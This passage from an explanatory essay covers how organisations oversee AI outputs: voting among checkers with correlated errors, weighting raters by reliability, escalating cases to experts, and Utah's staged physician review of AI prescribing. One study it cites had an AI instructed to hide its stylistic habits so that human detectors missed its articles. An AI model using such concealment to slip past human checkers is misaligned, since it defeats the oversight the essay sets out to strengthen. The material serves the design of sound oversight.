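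However, a random test has to be good at exposing faults. Zhang and colleagues also describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random. If one of 200 requirements is broken, each pick has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. If every pick is made from all 200, the organiser would need about 600 checks for a 95% chance of finding the broken one, so it would be quicker to check each requirement once. Freivalds' check is much more efficient because an error anywhere in the product can affect the result of every test.

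The theory has no data from people. Dividing work into small pieces can also introduce new mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Some judges flagged invalid arguments, but opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Splitting a check helps most when each piece is a question with a definite answer, such as whether two numbers match.

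### What the checker still has to know

Legible solutions, critiques and formal proofs each remove a different part of the work:

| Design | What the checker no longer has to do | Skill that remains | Protection if the checker pays no attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible solution | Untangle a confusing argument | Following each step and knowing the facts it relies on | None, unless the developer also runs the trained verifier |
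| Critique | Find the fault | Telling true objections from false ones | As good as the critic, if the checker simply follows it |
| Machine-checked proof | Follow the argument | Reading the formal statement and its definitions | Complete against invalid steps, none against a wrong statement |

Formal proofs provide the strongest minimum guarantee, but they require the rarest skill. This is less of a problem because an expert can approve a formal statement once, whereas a reader has to follow each legible solution and weigh each critique afresh. If a bank's expert approves the statement about negative balances, the bank can require every later version of the program to come with a proof of it, and staff who can't read Lean can reject any version without a valid proof.

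This works only for requirements that somebody can write down exactly. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or a sensible treatment for a particular patient. A person can use critiques to check these, but will often need to know something about the subject.

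## Pooling checkers and passing hard cases to experts

When one checker doesn't know enough to judge an answer or a critique of it, an organisation can ask several people and take a vote, or refer the item to an expert. Voting helps only if the checkers make different mistakes, and referral only if the right items reach the expert.

### What a vote can add

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majority voting in 1785. Suppose five people each judge whether an item is acceptable, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

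10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick which three or four people are right.

| Accuracy of each checker | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 32% |

Voting makes good checkers better and bad ones worse. It can also backfire with checkers whose overall accuracy looks good. The novice in the first section's example is right about 89% of 1,000 outputs, but catches only 30% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. This is what five such novices would achieve under different rules, if their errors were independent:

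| Who has to object | Harmful outputs stopped (of 20) | Good outputs rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One novice working alone | 6 | 98 |
| At least one of five | 17 | 401 |
| At least two of five | 9 | 80 |
| At least three of five | 3 | 8 |

A majority vote stops half as much harm as a single novice, because three novices rarely notice the same fault. Requiring two objections does better than the single novice in both columns. Under any of these rules, the group is better than one novice at telling harmful outputs from good ones. The number of objections required determines how readily the group rejects an output, and a simple majority is often the wrong choice when harmful outputs are hard to spot.

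### When checkers share a mistake

Checkers who trained in the same way or believe the same myth don't make independent errors. Suppose each checker is right 90% of the time on 60% of items, but only 15% of the time on the other 40% because of a common misconception. Each checker is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only about 61% of the time, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. A majority of a thousand would be right 60% of the time, because it would get nearly all of the easier items right and nearly all of the others wrong.

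*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective number = number of voters ÷ (1 + (number of voters − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote of a thousand people fluctuates about as much as that of ten independent voters. This doesn't measure whether the vote is right. If shared influences never push the checkers' accuracy on an item below 50%, a big enough group still reaches the right answer. If they push it below 50%, as with the misconception above, adding people can't correct the error. That may be why, in the experiment on reasoning text, even the answers that most participants agreed on were usually wrong.

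AI judges seem especially prone to shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about two independent judges. It compared the panel's actual accuracy with a simulation in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but made them independently. The simulation accounted for some questions being harder for every judge, so the gap in accuracy measures only the dependence between judges that difficulty can't explain. A developer needs questions with trusted answers to measure shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses such questions to record which judges make mistakes together.

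*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that unanimous approval can even be a bad sign when checkers' votes are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones. Suppose five checkers each independently approve 90% of good items, so they unanimously approve 59% of them. On bad items they share a blind spot, so they unanimously approve 70% and unanimously reject the rest. Unanimous approval is then somewhat more likely for a bad item than for a good one, while an item with exactly one objection must be good.

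### Five people who could recognise AI writing

Voting can work very well when the checkers are skilled and look for different things. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge whether a person or an AI had written non-fiction articles. Each batch contained 30 human articles and 30 AI articles with the same headlines.

Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch, but also flagged 52% of the human-written ones as AI. They were barely better than chance, yet rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Five people who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged 4% of the human-written ones, with an average confidence of 4.4.

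The five frequent users then judged 300 articles, and their majority vote got only one wrong. Individually, they caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles. The weakest treated informal language as a sign of a human author. For the last batch, the researchers told the AI how to hide its usual habits, and this person missed all 30 AI articles.

The vote was still right about every article in that batch because the others relied on different clues. One had noticed how often AI articles featured someone called Emily or Sarah, and another checked whether the quotations sounded natural. The group made its only mistake when the three members who concentrated most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few problems with either.

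The articles came from 2024 models, so these clues may not work on newer ones. Half of the articles were AI-written, and readers can stay alert more easily when fakes are that common than when they are rare. Still, voting probably wouldn't have made the inexperienced readers reliable. Even if their errors were independent, five of them voting by majority would catch about 62% of AI articles and wrongly flag about 53% of human ones.

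### Giving better checkers more weight

An organisation could give good checkers more votes if it knew who they were. Confidence is a poor guide, since the inexperienced readers were almost as sure as the skilled ones, although weighting by confidence may have helped debate judges a little. Measured accuracy is better. If errors are independent and a checker is equally accurate on good and bad items, the best weight for their vote is:

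weight = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

This gives a weight of 2.2 to someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 to someone who is right 60% of the time, and zero to someone who guesses. One 90% checker would narrowly outvote five 60% checkers who all disagreed with that checker.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each person's reliability without an answer key. The method starts with provisional answers, for instance from a majority vote. It compares each person's judgments with those answers to estimate how often that person makes each kind of error, then uses the estimates to weight the votes and produce better answers. It repeats these two steps until the results settle. The method needs several people to judge each item.

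Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while training a language model on the labels. Their method gives each rater an expertise between 0 and 1, and assumes that:

chance of a rater's label = expertise × model's predicted chance of that label + (1 − expertise) ÷ number of possible labels

A rater with an expertise of 0 is guessing. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together until they fit the collected labels as well as possible. Raters who keep contradicting the patterns in everyone's labels end up with low expertise values, and the model learns little from their labels. One label per item is enough because the model can find patterns across many items.

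In one test, crowdworkers had labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. The researchers used labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with a trusted answer key and the 150 who agreed least. The smaller of two models reached these accuracies:

| How the researchers used the labels | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each comment | 66.6% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 69.9% |
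| Every label kept, all raters treated alike | 70.8% |
| REALM | 73.1% |

Majority voting did worse than leaving the disagreements in the data. When unreliable raters win a vote, the model is trained only on their answer, whereas keeping every label preserves the minority's answers too. Choosing the best and worst workers favoured REALM, because it depends on differences between raters. REALM made no real difference on another dataset, where the raters were trained and about equally good.

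Estimates of raters' reliability can be wrong when most raters share a mistake, because a method that starts from the majority's answers may rate the correct minority as unreliable. REALM did overcome a bad majority in one simulation, where two of three raters answered two-option questions wrongly 90% of the time. With REALM, a large model reached 76% accuracy, compared with 26% when the researchers treated all raters alike. The model's existing knowledge of the subject was presumably enough to distinguish the good rater from the others, which wouldn't be possible on a subject it had no knowledge of.

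### Deciding what reaches the expert

Instead of pooling novices, an organisation can have them handle most items and escalate some to an expert. How much this helps depends on who or what chooses the items to escalate. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and that the novice catches 30% of them and the expert 90%. The novice wrongly flags 10% of harmless outputs and the expert 5%, and the expert's verdict is final on anything they read.

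| What goes to the expert | Outputs the expert reads | Harmful outputs stopped | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 98 |
| Whatever the novice flags | 104 | 5 | 5 |
| A random selection | 104 | 7 | 93 |
| Outputs chosen by a rule that finds half of the harmful ones | 104 | 12 | 93 |
| That rule's choices, plus whatever else the novice flags | 196 | 12 | 9 |

If the novice forwards only what looks wrong to them, at most six of the 20 harmful outputs reach the expert, and the rest go through however good the expert is. The expert mostly corrects the novice's false alarms, which is useful but doesn't stop any more harm. A rule that doesn't depend on the novice's judgement can send ten harmful outputs to the expert, who stops nine. The novice stops three of the other ten, for a total of 12.

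The trigger for escalation therefore shouldn't depend on the skill that the checker lacks. The last row shows both approaches combined. The rule catches harm that the novice would miss, and the expert corrects the novice's false alarms, but this takes almost twice as much expert time.

### Rules, doubts and random samples

An automatic trigger can use facts that anyone or a simple program can check, such as whether an action is reversible, how much money it involves or whether a patient is under 18. An expert has to work out which facts predict harm, but only when writing the rule. The rule will miss harmful items that look ordinary by every measure it uses.

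Disagreement between checkers can also be a reason to send an output to an expert. If an expert read everything that at least one of the five novices flagged, they would see 17 of the 20 harmful outputs and stop about 15, but they would also have to read about 400 good ones. This works only if the novices miss different harmful outputs.

Another option is to let checkers answer "I can't tell". This might have helped the one EduPanel expert who admitted not knowing enough about cell division, but not the 11 who accepted the same faulty explanation without expressing doubt. Asking about checkers' background could work better than asking how sure they feel. For example, a company could automatically reassign a program if the reviewer has never used the language it's written in. Checkers also need to be free to abstain without losing pay or looking slow, or they will guess.

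Random sampling doesn't require knowing where harm is likely to be. It stops little harm directly, so it is mainly useful for measuring what the other checks miss. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a month and ten are harmful. A 10% sample has about a 35% chance of missing all ten. If 50 are harmful, the chance of missing them all falls below 1%. Sampling can therefore reveal a widespread problem fairly quickly, but it is a poor way to find an isolated error.

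### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Utah is using several of these methods in a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults can use Nolla Health's app to get a prescription without visiting a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a slightly different version, with a stricter first stage and less frequent reviews later:

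| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription in advance, for 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance |
| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Auditors review at least 10% every month |

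According to the state, a pilot can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians and the AI have agreed in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed none of its "hard stops". These rules automatically block a prescription or send the patient to a person, for instance if the patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full physician review. Patients can ask to speak to a physician at any time.

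Starting with full review is sensible because nobody yet knows which cases the AI gets wrong. But a clean record over a small number of patients is weak evidence. If none of 100 prescriptions is harmful, the true rate of harmful prescriptions could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If none of 600 is harmful, that limit would be about 0.5%.

Checkers can also agree with a recommendation that is wrong. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If physicians see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, some of that agreement may be automation bias, and two physicians who see the same recommendation may make the same mistake. The comparison would be much more informative if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

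The hard stops don't rely on a physician's attention, but they rely on correct information. A rule about pregnancy works only if the patient discloses the pregnancy. If the AI judges the severity of the acne from a photograph, the rule about severe cases depends on the same skill that the physicians are supposed to be checking.

When review comes later, some harm will happen before it. Accepting that harm is easier to justify for an acne cream, which a patient can usually stop using, than for a drug that can do permanent damage after one dose. Utah limits Nolla to low-risk creams and gels and excludes controlled substances from all its prescribing pilots.

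Utah's earlier pilots, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, have numerical targets for each stage. For Legion, a company that renews psychiatric medication, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement on 250 requests that a physician reviews in advance. It then requires over 99% on 1,000 that a physician reviews afterwards, before review is reduced to monthly random samples. For another company, Doctronic, the state originally required 250 prescriptions in total before the second stage, but now requires 250 for each group of medications. This is an improvement, because a good record with one kind of drug is little evidence about another.

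The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wanted the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, warning that patients who keep renewing medication without an assessment might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a renewal can match the original prescription perfectly even when the treatment is no longer right for the patient. The state also limits the number of renewals before a patient has to see a clinician, which addresses the objection more directly and only requires someone to count renewals, a task that takes no medical skill.

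After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a clinician was still authorising every request, so this record can't show how safe the later stages will be.

### When the work outgrows the experts

Escalation depends on the expert having time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the work of review as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. Once this exceeds the time reviewers have, they must skip items or rush them. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions gave them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

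More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose an expert can read 500 outputs a month, chosen at random, and novices check the rest. With 1,000 outputs a month and a 2% error rate, eight of the 20 harmful outputs get through. Then the error rate halves to 1%, but the number of outputs rises to 10,000. The expert now sees only five of the 100 harmful outputs, and 67 get through even if there are enough novices to check the rest to the same standard.

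Naito's argument applies mainly where anybody can submit work and AI makes it easy to produce. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up. Hiring helps for a while, but if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers is enough for only about 2.6 years.

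Naito proposes limiting how much enters review, using features that a program can count, such as an application's length and number of claims. Experts then don't have to decide which applications deserve their time, but good long applications could be delayed. In Naito's simulations, the limits typically gained about three years over adding reviewers alone, though this figure is only a rough guide because it depends on assumed growth rates.

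Pooling makes the shortage worse, since five votes per item take five times as much work. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per judgement, or $10 for each article that all five frequent users read, and acknowledge that this is impractical for moderating a busy online forum. An organisation can reduce the work by stopping as soon as three people agree, which gives the same verdict as a full vote of five. If each checker is right 90% of the time, this takes an average of about 3.3 readers per item.

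Sampling scales better if it is used to measure the error rate. A random sample of 500 decisions estimates that rate about as precisely for 100,000 decisions as for 10,000, so the expert's workload needn't grow. But as the number of decisions grows, checking the sample directly prevents a smaller share of the harm, so somebody has to be able to pause or restrict the system when the estimated error rate rises.

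Experts can also spend their time on decisions that apply to many cases. Nolla's AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, so one careful review of that list protects every later patient from drugs that aren't on it. But checking whether patients really have mild acne still takes time for each new patient.
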